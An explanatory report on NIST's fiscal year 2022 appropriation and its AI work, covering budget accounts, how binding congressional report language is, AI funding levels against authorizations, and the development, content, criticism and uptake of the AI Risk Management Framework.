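# The US appropriation for fiscal year 2022 and NIST's work on AI measurement and standards

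## How Congress funds NIST and directs its AI work

The Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2022, funded most US government agencies for fiscal year 2022 (FY2022), which ran from 1 October 2021 to 30 September 2022. President Biden signed it on 15 March 2022. The act raised the main research account of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) from $788 million to $850 million. In a text published with the act, Congress also told NIST to spend at least $31 million on research and measurement in artificial intelligence (AI), and to continue developing a framework for managing the risks of AI systems. Neither instruction changed much, because NIST already had nearly that much money for AI and Congress had ordered the framework more than a year before.

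NIST is the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and in 1988 gave it its present name and a broader mission to help US industry compete. In *The National Institute of Standards and Technology*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service (Congress's research office), Sargent (2022) counted about 3,000 employees and 3,500 visiting researchers and associates. They work out how to measure things, run tests that let people compare products, and help to write technical standards. Their work covers a wide range of subjects, and in FY2022 Congress also wanted NIST to develop a test for pyrrhotite, a mineral that can crack concrete foundations, and to study industrial chemicals in firefighters' protective clothing.

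NIST is not a regulator, so it cannot order a company to test an AI system, forbid the system's sale or fine anyone. Much standards work happens in private bodies, where engineers from companies, universities and government agree on standards that firms can adopt or ignore. A NIST method becomes compulsory only when someone with the authority to do so, such as a regulator or a government buyer, requires it.

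Congress funds NIST through three accounts. Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS) covers the work of NIST's own laboratories. Industrial Technology Services covers programs outside them, chiefly a network of centers that advise smaller manufacturers. Construction of Research Facilities covers buildings and repairs. STRS received $850 million of NIST's roughly $1.23 billion in FY2022, and Congress's instructions on AI fall under it.

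### From the President's request to a spending plan

Each year the President sends Congress a budget request, which agencies support with detailed justifications. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees then prepare their own bills. The Commerce, Justice, Science bill, one of twelve regular appropriations bills, funds NIST. A committee normally issues a report with its bill to explain the amounts and give agencies instructions. Negotiators from the two chambers agree on a single text, both chambers vote on it, and the President signs it.

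The appropriations process can be slow. For FY2022, the House committee reported its bill on 19 July 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2022 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2022). The Senate version appeared on 21 October, three weeks into the fiscal year, and the final act followed almost five months later. The request and both bills included more for STRS than the $850 million Congress eventually provided.

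Congress covered the gap with a temporary extension, *Public Law 117–43* (2021), which took effect on 30 September 2021, and later extensions kept agencies funded until March 2022. Such a law, called a continuing resolution, generally lets an agency keep spending at about the previous year's rate but bars it from starting activities that the previous year's money did not cover. NIST therefore spent the first five and a half months of FY2022 on roughly FY2021 terms. An agency in that position can pay its staff and continue existing projects, but it has good reason to delay hiring and new contracts because it cannot count on an increase. Once the full-year money arrives, the agency has about half the year left to plan how to use it. This disrupts work already under way, such as the AI risk framework, less than it would a new program.

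All of this concerns appropriations, the laws that provide money. An authorization is a law that sets up a program or gives an agency duties. It may also name a sum that Congress is permitted to appropriate for them later, but it does not itself allow the agency to spend money.

An authorized sum is weak evidence of what an agency will receive, because appropriations can differ widely from it. In 2007, for example, Congress authorized funding for NIST's laboratory and construction accounts at levels that would have doubled it in seven years, which takes growth of about 10 percent a year. In 2010 it replaced that plan with one to double the funding in eleven years, which takes about 6.5 percent a year. Sargent found that actual appropriations for the accounts grew by 3.6 percent a year from FY2006 to FY2016, or 42 percent in all.

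The appropriations act gives NIST one lump sum for STRS, with no line for AI. The AI figures, including the $31 million, and the AI instructions are instead in the explanatory statement, which the negotiators publish with the act to divide up its lump sums and tell agencies what Congress expects.

As the last step, section 528 of the act required the department or agency to submit a spending plan, signed by its head, to the appropriations committees for review. The plan was due within 45 days of the act's signing on 15 March 2022, which was 29 April.

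### How far an explanatory statement binds NIST

The part of the FY2022 statement that covers NIST, titled *Division B—Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2022*, begins with its own rules. Agencies "shall follow the directions" in both the act and the statement. The House committee's report, House Report 117-97, "carries the same weight" unless the act or the statement contradicts it. NIST's instructions for the year are therefore spread over at least two documents, and sometimes more, since the negotiators also adopted passages from earlier years' reports by reference.

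The opening also limits how NIST can move money from one use to another. The Congressional Record's *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mrs. Lowey* (2020), which accompanied the FY2021 act, gives the usual definitions in its part on agriculture. A "transfer" moves money from one account to another and always needs authority in a statute. "Reprogramming" moves money to a new purpose within the same account. Moving NIST money from AI to quantum research would be reprogramming, because both are funded from STRS. Under the FY2022 statement, an agency needs approval from the House and Senate committees before it cuts or reprograms any program that the statement names. If the committees give different answers and the agency cannot reconcile them, the request counts as refused. Agencies also had to submit such requests by 1 July 2022, three and a half months after the act was signed, unless circumstances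 were extraordinary.

The wording of each item also affects how much discretion NIST has. "No less than" sets a minimum, so NIST had to spend at least $49 million on quantum information science. "Up to" sets a maximum, as with the $2 million for protecting genetic data from cyberattack. Congress uses "directs" for orders and "encourages" for suggestions.

Most of this direction is not legally binding. The leading case is *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), in which the Indian Health Service had closed a regional program for disabled children to use the staff elsewhere. Congress had funded the Service through lump sums and had never mentioned the program in an appropriations act, though committees had written about it in their reports. The Supreme Court held unanimously that an agency may decide how to divide a lump sum, so long as it stays within the statute, and that what committees write about the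 money creates no legal requirement. If Congress wants to bind an agency to a figure, it has to put the figure in the act.

The Court drew on a 1975 decision of the Comptroller General, who heads what is now the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The Navy had chosen a fighter aircraft that did not meet the conditions in a conference report, the text agreed by a committee of House and Senate negotiators. LTV Aerospace, a losing bidder, protested. The Comptroller General found that the Navy had ignored the wishes of Congress but had not broken the law.

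That decision also means that section 4 of the FY2021 act does not turn the explanatory statement into law. Section 4 gives the statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as a joint statement from a conference committee, which is the highest rank such texts have. But the text that the Navy disregarded also came from a conference committee, and it was not legally binding.

Some of the related rules are binding, though. Section 528 of the FY2022 act requires the spending plan, and section 505 sets the reprogramming procedures. NIST could lawfully have spent less than $31 million on AI, but these rules would have made it hard to do so without Congress noticing.

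In practice agencies follow report language, because the same committees write the next year's bill. The Supreme Court noted in *Lincoln v. Vigil* that an agency that ignores what Congress expects may face serious political consequences. In its July 2020 report on the FY2021 bill, House Report 116-455, the House Appropriations Committee reminded the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, another Commerce Department agency, that "comity has existed" between Congress and the executive branch over following report language, and said it expected this to continue. The appeal to comity, or courtesy between branches of government, suggests that the committee did not see compliance as a legal duty.

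NIST treated the committee's requests as obligations, though evidently not as urgent ones. In the same House report, the committee had asked for an account of how NIST was carrying out its 2019 plan for AI standards, and for another on career paths for federal staff who work on them. NIST answered both requests in *A Report to Congress*, where it calls them "requirements", although neither was in the act. The committee had wanted the answers within 180 days of enactment, which would have been late June 2021. NIST's report is dated 1 March 2022, about eight months after that deadline.

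### What Congress had already told NIST to do about AI

In February 2019, President Trump issued an executive order on AI that told NIST to plan how federal agencies should take part in developing technical standards for it. NIST published the plan that August. Congress followed with two sets of instructions at the end of 2020, days apart and through different channels.

One directive came with the FY2021 appropriations. In July 2020, the House Appropriations Committee had proposed that NIST bring outside groups together "to identify the necessary steps needed to develop a framework" for managing AI risks. NIST was to set up a process for consulting them and set a timeline within 180 days, then update the committee twice a year until the framework was finished and public.

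The negotiators changed this in the final statement, which the Congressional Record printed on 21 December 2020. They directed NIST to set up a process, involving many interested groups, "for the development of an AI Risk Management Framework" that would deal with how reliable, robust and trustworthy AI systems are. The House wording would have let NIST spend the year listing what needed doing, but the negotiators told it to start developing the framework. They kept the 180-day deadline only for setting up the consultation, described the whole effort as "multi-year", and left out the timeline and the twice-yearly updates. Whether NIST still owed the updates is arguable, since House report language stood unless the final statement contradicted it, and the negotiators had modified this passage without mentioning them.

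According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2021 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*, President Trump signed the appropriations act, Public Law 116-260, on 27 December 2020. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defense authorization. Section 5301 of that act gave NIST a standing mission in AI, and this time the statute itself listed the duties. They are now codified in section 278h-1 of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*.

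Section 5301 requires NIST to advance standards, guidelines and methods for AI, and to support technical standards for trustworthy AI. NIST uses "trustworthy" for systems with qualities such as safety, security, explainability, privacy and managed bias. NIST must also support standards for testing AI systems and their training data for bias, and take part in the bodies that write AI standards.

The most specific duty concerns the risk framework. Congress gave NIST's director two years from 1 January 2021 to "work to develop" a voluntary framework with other public and private organizations, and required periodic updates after that. This wording did not explicitly require NIST to publish the framework, but Congress was firmer about its contents. It wanted methods for building trustworthy systems, assessing their trustworthiness and reducing their risks, along with common definitions of terms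 such as fairness, robustness and transparency, and case studies of organizations using the framework. NIST was to draw on existing voluntary standards and industry practice, align the framework with international standards where appropriate, and never require anyone to use a particular product.

Two smaller tasks were due sooner, by 1 January 2022. NIST was to write guidance on voluntary data sharing among companies, federal agencies and federally funded research centers. It was also to develop best practices for documenting datasets used to train AI systems, including where the data came from, what uses are authorized, and which populations the data include or leave out.

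The statute requires much less of NIST on measurement. NIST's director "may" support research on benchmarks and auditing methods and "may" produce curated datasets for AI research, but is not required to do either. Congress did not add the power to set up testbeds, which are environments for trying out AI systems and finding how they fail, until the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. So when Congress wrote the FY2022 statement, NIST was required by statute to work on a risk framework but only permitted to build most of the tools for testing AI. Section 5301 also authorized $70.4 million for all of this work in FY2022, but an authorization does not itself provide money.

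NIST traces the framework to the Initiative Act. Its web page *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, updated in March 2026, lists that act and the CHIPS and Science Act as its mandates from Congress, but no appropriations act. In testimony, NIST has also described the framework as the work that the Initiative Act directed. This account gives slightly too little credit to the appropriators, who issued their instruction first and whose bill funded the work. It is legally correct, however, because the Initiative Act would still have required NIST to develop a framework by 1 January 2023 if the FY2022 statement had not mentioned one.

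## How much money Congress provided and how much was for AI

The FY2022 budget request was the first to follow the Initiative Act. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2022 Budget Submission to Congress* lists a base of $30.42 million and 22 positions for the AI program, which is what the program would receive without any expansion. NIST asked for another $15 million and 16 more positions, which would have increased the program's funding by about half. The House and Senate committees backed most or all of that increase. The final agreement set a floor of $31 million, only $0.58 million above the base.

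The House amounts below are from the House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2022* (House Report 117-97, 2021). The Senate amounts are from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2022*.

| Stage | STRS ($ million) | AI ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
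| Starting point | 788.0 (FY2021) | 30.42 (FY2022 base, 22 positions) |
| President's request | 915.57 | 45.42 (38 positions) |
| House bill | 937.57 | at least 12.5 above FY2021 |
| Senate draft | 913.07 | up to 15.0 above FY2021 |
| Final act and statement | 850.0 | at least 31.0 |

Neither committee gave a total for AI, but both totals can be estimated. For quantum research, the Senate committee described $61.8 million as $15 million above the FY2021 level, which implies that the FY2021 level equaled NIST's FY2022 base. If AI was counted the same way, the Senate figure was the full request of $45.42 million and the House figure was about $42.9 million. The House figure was smaller but more useful to NIST, because it was a minimum and the Senate's was a maximum.

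The House bill also gave STRS $22.0 million more than the President requested. The House committee set aside exactly that amount for investigating building collapses, so the higher total did not reflect greater support for AI. In the final statement, Congress expressly declined to adopt the House funding levels for STRS programs, which removed the guaranteed $12.5 million.

### Where the $62 million increase went

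STRS rose by $62 million, or 7.9 percent. However, Congress assigned $37.598 million of the account to 20 earmarks, which are projects with a named recipient and amount. That left about $812.4 million for NIST's own programs, an increase of $24.4 million, or 3.1 percent.

Congress had just brought earmarks back after a decade-long moratorium. Universities received 19 of the 20 in STRS, and the CNY Defense Alliance received the other, worth $200,000. The two largest, at $5 million each, were for research equipment at the University of Kansas Medical Center and a calibration laboratory at the University of Southern Mississippi. Some of the projects are close to NIST's work, but none of their titles mentions AI.

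Earmarks also inflated the growth in NIST's total budget, which rose by nearly 20 percent. *NIST Budget* (Ambrose, 2022), an article for the American Institute of Physics, puts the increase at 3 percent without earmarks. Including construction projects, earmarks came to $163.2 million, about 83 percent of the total increase. The largest was $60 million for medical research buildings at the University of South Alabama.

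The $24.4 million increase left in STRS was about $7 million less than the extra $31.43 million NIST had estimated it would need to continue its existing STRS work at higher pay and prices. Congress also wanted at least $2.5 million more for climate and energy measurement and $1.5 million more for cybersecurity. Money from the account also had to help pay for restarting NIST's research reactor, which had been offline since an accident in February 2021. Congress told NIST to look for unspent money from earlier years before cutting other programs to pay for the reactor.

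The floor for AI was 1.9 percent above the base. That increase can't be compared directly with inflation, because NIST's base already includes adjustments for rising costs. But NIST made those adjustments in 2021, assuming, for example, a 2.7 percent pay rise, and by early 2022 US consumer prices were rising at about 8 percent a year. The adjustments for STRS as a whole came to about 4 percent of its FY2021 funding. If the AI base included a similar allowance, the floor was about 6 percent above the FY2021 level. This was less than inflation, so an AI program held to $31 million could probably buy slightly less than the year before.

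NIST could spend more than the $31 million floor if it found the money elsewhere in STRS, so its actual AI spending in FY2022 may have been higher. The amount also depends on what counts as AI. The $45.42 million did not include the money NIST requested for applying AI to biological data, which was part of its biology research request, or for using machine learning to sort plastics, which was part of its recycling research request.

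NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, deals with this problem by separating projects mainly about AI from those where AI is part of something else, such as robotics. It reports that federal agencies spent $3.12 billion on both kinds of nondefense AI research in FY2023. NIST's FY2022 floor was about 1 percent of that.

### What the extra $15 million would have bought

NIST wanted to use $10 million of the increase to establish an institute for trustworthy AI. The institute would have been a consortium of government, companies and universities that worked on common obstacles to trustworthy AI and produced measurement methods and standards. NIST argued that it could not meet the demand for such work alone and "must look externally to increase capabilities and capacity". Its detailed budget put $7.5 million of the $15 million into grants. Pay and benefits for new staff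 would have taken only about $1.8 million in the first year, partly because NIST expected to fill the positions gradually.

The other $5 million was for research inside NIST. Ten of the 16 proposed positions were for specialists in using machine learning in fields such as advanced manufacturing, materials, industrial controls and communications. Another five were for computer scientists, a statistician and an applied mathematician, and the last was administrative. NIST also planned a national network for sharing materials data. Much of this money would therefore have helped NIST use AI in its existing fields rather than work out how to test other people's AI systems. The loss of the institute probably mattered more for AI measurement and standards.

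NIST predicted that it would have 24 AI research partnerships by 2026 with the increase and 5 without it. NIST made these forecasts to support its own request, and the number of partnerships is a poor guide to the quality of the standards they produce.

The Senate draft had also directed NIST to continue work on the AI risk framework "within the increase provided for AI". The final statement kept the instruction but provided no separate sum for it, so NIST had to pay for the framework from the same limited funds as its other work.

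### Why the final sums fell

The main reason was bargaining over defense spending, which had little to do with AI. Appropriations bills are subject to the Senate filibuster, so Democrats needed Republican votes to pass them. *Final FY22 Science Budgets Fall Short of Aspirations* (Thomas, Ambrose and colleagues, 2022) reports that Republicans used this leverage to raise defense spending and reduce the increases that Democrats wanted in non-defense spending, which includes NIST's budget. Republicans wanted "parity" between the two parts of the budget, and the final agreement came close to it.

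Other NIST programs did about as badly as AI. The administration had requested $20 million more for climate and energy measurement, and Congress guaranteed $2.5 million. The administration had also requested $15 million more for quantum research, and the final minimum was $2.2 million above the base. For advanced communications and semiconductors, Congress guaranteed only the previous year's funding. AI did slightly worse than quantum research, but there is no sign in these figures that the negotiators singled it out.

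The final minimum that Congress set for AI left almost no money for expansion, so the five-and-a-half-month wait for full-year funding affected AI work less than it would have if Congress had granted the request.

### What Congress had authorized

The $31 million floor was $39.4 million less than the $70.4 million that the Initiative Act had authorized for FY2022, or 44 percent of the authorized amount. Most of this gap existed before the final negotiations began. The President had requested $45.42 million, about 65 percent of the authorized amount, and neither committee had proposed a guaranteed sum close to $70.4 million.

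The Initiative Act authorized money for NIST but did not provide it, although some summaries treat the authorizations as money that Congress gave NIST. The amount authorized for FY2022 was more than twice the minimum that Congress set for NIST's AI program that year.

### AI funding after FY2022

The administration asked for another $15 million for AI in FY2023, this time including testbeds for regularly evaluating AI systems. Separately, NIST contributed $4.7 million in FY2023 and $1.3 million in FY2024 to the National AI Research Institutes, a group of research centers led by the National Science Foundation. These contributions supported outside AI research, though on a smaller scale than the $10 million institute NIST had proposed.

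NIST (2024) told its advisory committee that it launched the US AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced AI models, in FY2024 by moving $10.0 million from existing STRS work. The institute therefore began without a new appropriation. For FY2025 the Biden administration requested $50 million for the institute, according to *FY 25 Budget Requests Released*, an article in the trade newsletter WTTL. *AI Highlights from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal*, a brief from the AI policy research group IAPS, reports a request of $65 million for the Commerce Department's AI work, including the institute.

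That expansion did not happen on the scale requested. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) shows that STRS received $1,080 million in FY2024, including $222.8 million for earmarks. The remaining $857.2 million equals what Congress provided for the whole account in FY2025, which had no earmarks, so the account had no overall increase to fund a $50 million institute. NIST's entire AI program had $51.0 million that year.

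The safety institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Its funding is now part of the AI line in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. The table below combines that line with STRS figures from *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST budget and policy officials. The percentages compare AI funding with the part of STRS that NIST can spend on its own programs.

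| Fiscal year | STRS total ($ million) | STRS without earmarks ($ million) | AI ($ million) | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 850.0 | 812.4 | at least 31.0 | at least 3.8% |
| 2025 | 857.2 | 857.2 | 51.0 | 5.9% |
| 2026 | 1,249.2 | 843.9 | 56.0 | 6.6% |
| 2027 (request) | 729.2 | 729.2 | 73.0 | 10.0% |

AI funding in FY2026 was about 80 percent above the FY2022 minimum, while the rest of the account, excluding earmarks, barely grew. The comparison is approximate because actual FY2022 AI funding may have been higher and NIST has reorganized its budget categories. AI positions rose from 22 in the FY2022 base to 93 in FY2026, though part of the increase may reflect a change in how NIST counts them. Even so, AI clearly became a larger part of NIST's work. Its FY2026 funding was still less than Congress had authorized for FY2022.

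These figures are appropriations, and actual spending in a given year can differ a lot from them. In FY2025 NIST had $51.0 million for AI but obligated, or committed to salaries, contracts, grants and other costs, only $38.2 million. Unspent STRS money can carry over, and NIST expected to obligate $70.0 million for AI in FY2026, compared with that year's appropriation of $56.0 million.

The administration's FY2027 request would shift the balance much further, increasing only NIST's AI program beyond cost adjustments. It would cut quantum research by 32 percent and the main program of basic measurement research by about a fifth. The whole AI increase, about $16 million, would go to CAISI, raising its funding from $11 million to $27 million. That is nearly as much as the floor for NIST's entire AI program in FY2022. Gates and Szakal give the new total as $28 million, apparently because they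 count the program's cost adjustments as part of the increase.

By 16 June 2026 the House had drafted an FY2027 bill with $1 billion for STRS. Earmarks accounted for $274.6 million of that, leaving $725.4 million for NIST's laboratories, slightly less than the administration had requested. Under that draft, any increase for AI would have to come from the funding for other laboratory research.

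## The instruction to continue the risk framework, and the framework NIST published

In a two-sentence instruction for FY2022, the U.S. Congress told NIST to continue developing the risk framework that the FY2021 statement had ordered. It also gave NIST 180 days, until 11 September 2022, to report to the appropriations committees on its consultation with outside groups, its progress and the time it needed to finish a first version.

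The only new duty in this instruction was the report. Congress had already specified in the Initiative Act which methods the framework should contain and that it should be voluntary, and did not repeat those details.

The Senate draft had also explained why the framework mattered. The Senate Appropriations Committee noted that the European Commission had recently proposed the AI Act, which would impose binding rules on high-risk uses of AI. The committee wanted NIST's framework to inform such rules while governments were still writing them, so that American and European methods would stay compatible. It therefore told NIST to work "expeditiously". The negotiators kept the reporting requirement almost word for word but dropped the explanation and the call for speed.

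NIST still did some of what the committee wanted. Alongside the finished framework, it published "crosswalks", tables that match the framework's concepts to those in other documents, including the proposed EU act. These help a company reuse its paperwork, but following NIST's framework does not make a product legal in Europe.

### A schedule that predates the act

Most of the dates below are from NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021), a web page on the framework's history. The comment deadlines are from NIST's announcements of the request for information, the concept paper and the first draft.

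| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 July 2021 | Request for information; replies due 15 September after an extension |
| 19–21 October 2021 | First workshop |
| 13 December 2021 | Concept paper; comments due 25 January 2022 |
| 15 March 2022 | President Biden signs the FY2022 act |
| 17 March 2022 | First draft; comments due 29 April |
| 29–31 March 2022 | Second workshop |
| 18 August 2022 | Second draft |
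| 11 September 2022 | Report to the appropriations committees due |
| 18–19 October 2022 | Third workshop |
| 26 January 2023 | Version 1.0 |
| 30 March 2023 | First complete version of the companion Playbook |

The first draft came out two days after the signing, so the act cannot have prompted it. NIST had already said in December 2021 that it aimed to release version 1.0 in early 2023. By the second draft the target was January 2023, according to FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft*, and NIST met it. The FY2022 instruction did not visibly speed up this schedule.

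From March 2022, the appropriation helped pay for the framework by covering the staff who read the comments, ran the last two workshops and wrote the second draft. But NIST would probably have funded this work under any likely budget, because the Initiative Act already required the agency to do it.

The two earlier instructions are more likely to have caused the work, though NIST was a little late on both. The FY2021 statement gave NIST until 25 June 2021 to set up a consultation process. If the request for information counts as the start of that process, NIST missed the date by about five weeks. The Initiative Act's two-year period ended on 1 January 2023, and NIST published version 1.0 of the framework 25 days later. This arguably broke no legal deadline, because the act did not explicitly require publication. The target NIST set in December 2021 also suggests that it never treated 1 January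 as its deadline.

It is unclear whether NIST sent the 180-day report. NIST's history of the framework lists drafts and workshops but no report to the appropriators. That is weak evidence that NIST failed to send one, because Congress asked for a report to the committees and did not ask NIST to publish it. By the deadline, the second draft and NIST's planned completion date were public.

Another congressional committee was also following the work. On 29 September 2022, 18 days after the report was due, Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's work on trustworthy AI, testified at a hearing titled *Trustworthy AI* (2022), held by a subcommittee of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. The committee listed NIST's "ongoing efforts" on the framework among the topics in its hearing notice. It oversees NIST but does not write the agency's appropriations, so the testimony did not replace the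 report.

### What the framework means by risk and trustworthiness

FedScoop reported that between the two drafts, NIST clarified the results it wanted organizations to achieve, added a section on the intended audience and explained how AI risks differ from those of ordinary software. Ordinary software mostly does what its programmers wrote, but an AI system's behavior also depends on its training data, which can change over time in ways that are hard to notice.

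NIST's finished *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a little over 40 pages long. It defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, but gives no formula for combining them. The simplest formula would multiply the two. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications from qualified people. If its screening software wrongly rejects 2 percent of them, 200 people are harmed. If there is a 1 percent chance that all 10,000 files leak, the expected number of people harmed is 100. These figures rank the two risks only if a lost interview is about as bad as a leaked file, and the framework leaves that judgment to the employer.

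NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- valid and reliable: it does the job it is meant for, and does so consistently
- safe: it does not endanger people, property or the environment
- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and recovers from failures
- accountable and transparent: people can find out about the system and who answers for it
- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it reached a result and what the result means
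- privacy-enhanced: it protects personal information
- fair: its makers and users keep harmful bias under control

The first is necessary for the rest, since a system that does its job badly cannot be trustworthy however well it protects privacy. Accountability and transparency apply to all the others. The characteristics can also conflict. For example, an employer that never records applicants' ethnicity protects their privacy but has trouble checking whether its software treats ethnic groups equally.

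NIST acknowledges that these qualities are hard to measure. It says there is no consensus on robust and verifiable methods, and warns that people can game or oversimplify metrics. Laboratory results may not hold in real use. A developer and its customer may measure risk differently, and the developer may not disclose its methods. Where AI replaces human judgment, a fair test also needs a measure of how well people did the job, and that measure often doesn't exist.

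### The four functions, applied to a hiring model

The second half of the framework, called the Core, groups the work of managing risk into four functions. NIST divides these into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a result to achieve without prescribing a technique.

| Function | What the organization does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, responsibilities and a culture of managing risk | 6 | 19 |
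| Map | Works out the system's purpose, setting and possible effects | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides what to do about the risks and follows up | 4 | 13 |

A company might want to buy a model that scores résumés and passes the best to its recruiters. Because Govern applies to the whole company, the company should do much of the Govern work before the purchase. It identifies the employment laws that apply, keeps an inventory of its AI systems and decides who has the authority to switch one off. Senior executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. Because the model comes from a vendor, the company also needs a policy on suppliers and a plan in case the product fails.

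Under Map, the company writes down which jobs the model will screen for, what the model can't do, and how recruiters will oversee it. The company also considers the applicants, who never operate the model but bear most of the harm if it is wrong. It records how much risk it is willing to accept, and it may decide at this point that the model is a bad idea and stop.

Under Measure, the company tests whether people with high scores do well in the job, how the model handles personal data, and whether anyone can explain a score to a rejected applicant. It should involve assessors who did not build the model, and it should record any risks it cannot measure so that they are not forgotten. If the tests show that the model passes 30 percent of men and 21 percent of women, women's selection rate is 70 percent of men's.

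In Manage, the company decides how to respond to the risks and documents its choice. It can fix the model, restrict its use, accept the remaining risk or abandon the purchase. If it goes ahead, it monitors the results, gives applicants a way to appeal and keeps a means of shutting the model down. If the applicant pool or the job changes, the company should return to Map.

The Playbook, an online companion to the framework, suggests actions and documents for each subcategory of the Core, but NIST does not intend it as a checklist. A profile adapts the Core's functions to a particular setting or technology, and the framework gives hiring as an example. An organization can also write one profile of its current practice and another of the practice it wants, then work on the differences.

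### Criticism: no obligation and no thresholds

The main criticism is that the framework is voluntary and that an organization can follow it and still deploy a bad system. In 1978 US employment regulators adopted a rule of thumb that treats a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's as evidence of discrimination. The model in the hiring example would fail that test, at 70 percent, but NIST's framework has no such threshold. It tells organizations to follow their sector's existing rules, or to define a "reasonable" risk tolerance themselves if there are none. In a field without rules, two companies could therefore get the same results from the same tests and make opposite decisions while both following the framework.

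The Initiative Act called for "a voluntary risk management framework", as the law firm Wiley noted in *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST's defenders can reasonably cite the Act against the complaint that the framework is voluntary. The Act is a poor answer to the complaint about thresholds, because voluntary guidance can still recommend numbers.

A better defense of leaving thresholds to organizations is that the framework has to serve hiring, medicine and power grids, and no single error rate would suit all of them. NIST also had few agreed measurements on which to base a threshold. But breadth is a weaker defense for the framework's profiles, which cover narrower subjects. NIST's 2024 profile on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, advises organizations to set minimum performance thresholds before they deploy a system, and again leaves the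 numbers to them.

### Who uses it

State legislatures have given the framework some legal force. Under a Texas law in effect since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defense if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or a similar recognized framework. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, as first passed, offered a comparable defense and directed companies to consider NIST's framework when designing their risk programs. The Colorado legislature postponed that law before it took effect. Both laws left the framework voluntary but gave companies a reason to keep evidence that they follow it.

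Federal agencies have based guidance on NIST's framework. In January 2025, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) page listed a State Department profile on AI and human rights, meant for governments, companies and civil society. In 2024 the Labor Department announced a guide to inclusive hiring with AI, which a group it funds had based on the framework. These documents show that agencies find the framework useful for advising others, but not that they manage their own AI systems well.

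There is less evidence about companies' use of the framework. NIST says that more than 240 organizations contributed to the *AI Risk Management Framework*, but that figure does not measure how many use it. NIST also collects examples of use in an online resource center, which partly meets the Initiative Act's request for case studies. These examples cannot show how common adoption is, and organizations with poor results have little reason to volunteer them. It is harder to determine whether adoption makes AI systems safer, and in version 1.0 NIST left the evaluation of the framework's effectiveness to future work.

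### Additions and a politically directed revision

NIST finished version 1.0 about two months after the release of ChatGPT, too early to cover generative AI in depth. President Biden ordered a companion document on generative AI in October 2023, and NIST published it as the generative AI profile on 26 July 2024. The profile describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or worsens, such as confidently stated falsehoods and help with making weapons. It suggests more than 200 actions to address them, organized under the framework's four functions.

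NIST is now working on further profiles. A draft profile for cybersecurity combines the AI framework with NIST's older cybersecurity framework, according to the National Law Review. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note dated 7 April, proposes another for critical infrastructure operators that use AI in settings such as industrial control systems. The main framework took 13 months to get from this early stage to version 1.0.

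The framework is also under revision. NIST had planned to review it with formal input from the AI community by 2028, and the Initiative Act requires periodic updates. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as NIST notes above its online copy of the framework's *Executive Summary*.

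These deletions would leave the four functions intact. The clearest target is one of the six Govern categories, under which organizations give priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risk. The generative AI profile covers misinformation more than the framework does. The effect on fairness testing is harder to predict. NIST could delete the diversity category and still tell the company in the hiring example to compare selection rates for men and women. Revising the generative AI profile would also affect the legal defense in Texas, which refers to the profile's most recent version.

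In mid-2026 NIST still described version 1.0 as "being revised" on its main *AI Risk Management Framework* page and listed no new draft. On 29 September President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By the next day, NIST had retitled its main AI topic page *Super intelligence*, though the risk framework listed on it kept its old name. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an article for a privacy professionals' association, the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

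A House bill would address both parts of the main criticism, but only for the federal government. Representative Ted Lieu's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026*, in a text dated 3 March, would have NIST write standards with minimum requirements for AI systems that agencies or their contractors operate, except in national security. The standards would have to be consistent with the framework and specific enough for someone to check compliance. NIST would send any standards that were ready to the Commerce Secretary, who can make them binding on agencies. The bill provides no money for this work.

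## The instruction to build tests and comparisons, and what NIST delivered

In the same paragraph of the FY2022 statement that set the $31 million minimum, the U.S. Congress directed NIST to develop resources that government, companies and universities could use to "train and test systems, model AI behavior, and compare systems". Congress encouraged NIST, but did not direct it, to meet growing demand for the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), a continuing comparison of face recognition algorithms, and to improve the test.

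Congress had given NIST an identically worded order before. The Senate Appropriations Committee wrote it in 2019 for the FY2020 bill, and Congress attached an $8 million increase for AI that year. In FY2022 the order came with almost no new money and no deadline, so NIST could comply largely by continuing its existing work.

The wish list for the FRVT also dates from 2019. The committee wanted NIST to:

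- test on a more varied mix of people and settings
- write educational material and work on image quality standards for those who collect face photographs
- test privacy technologies that protect templates, the numerical descriptions of faces that the software stores
- expand its testing infrastructure to support these improvements

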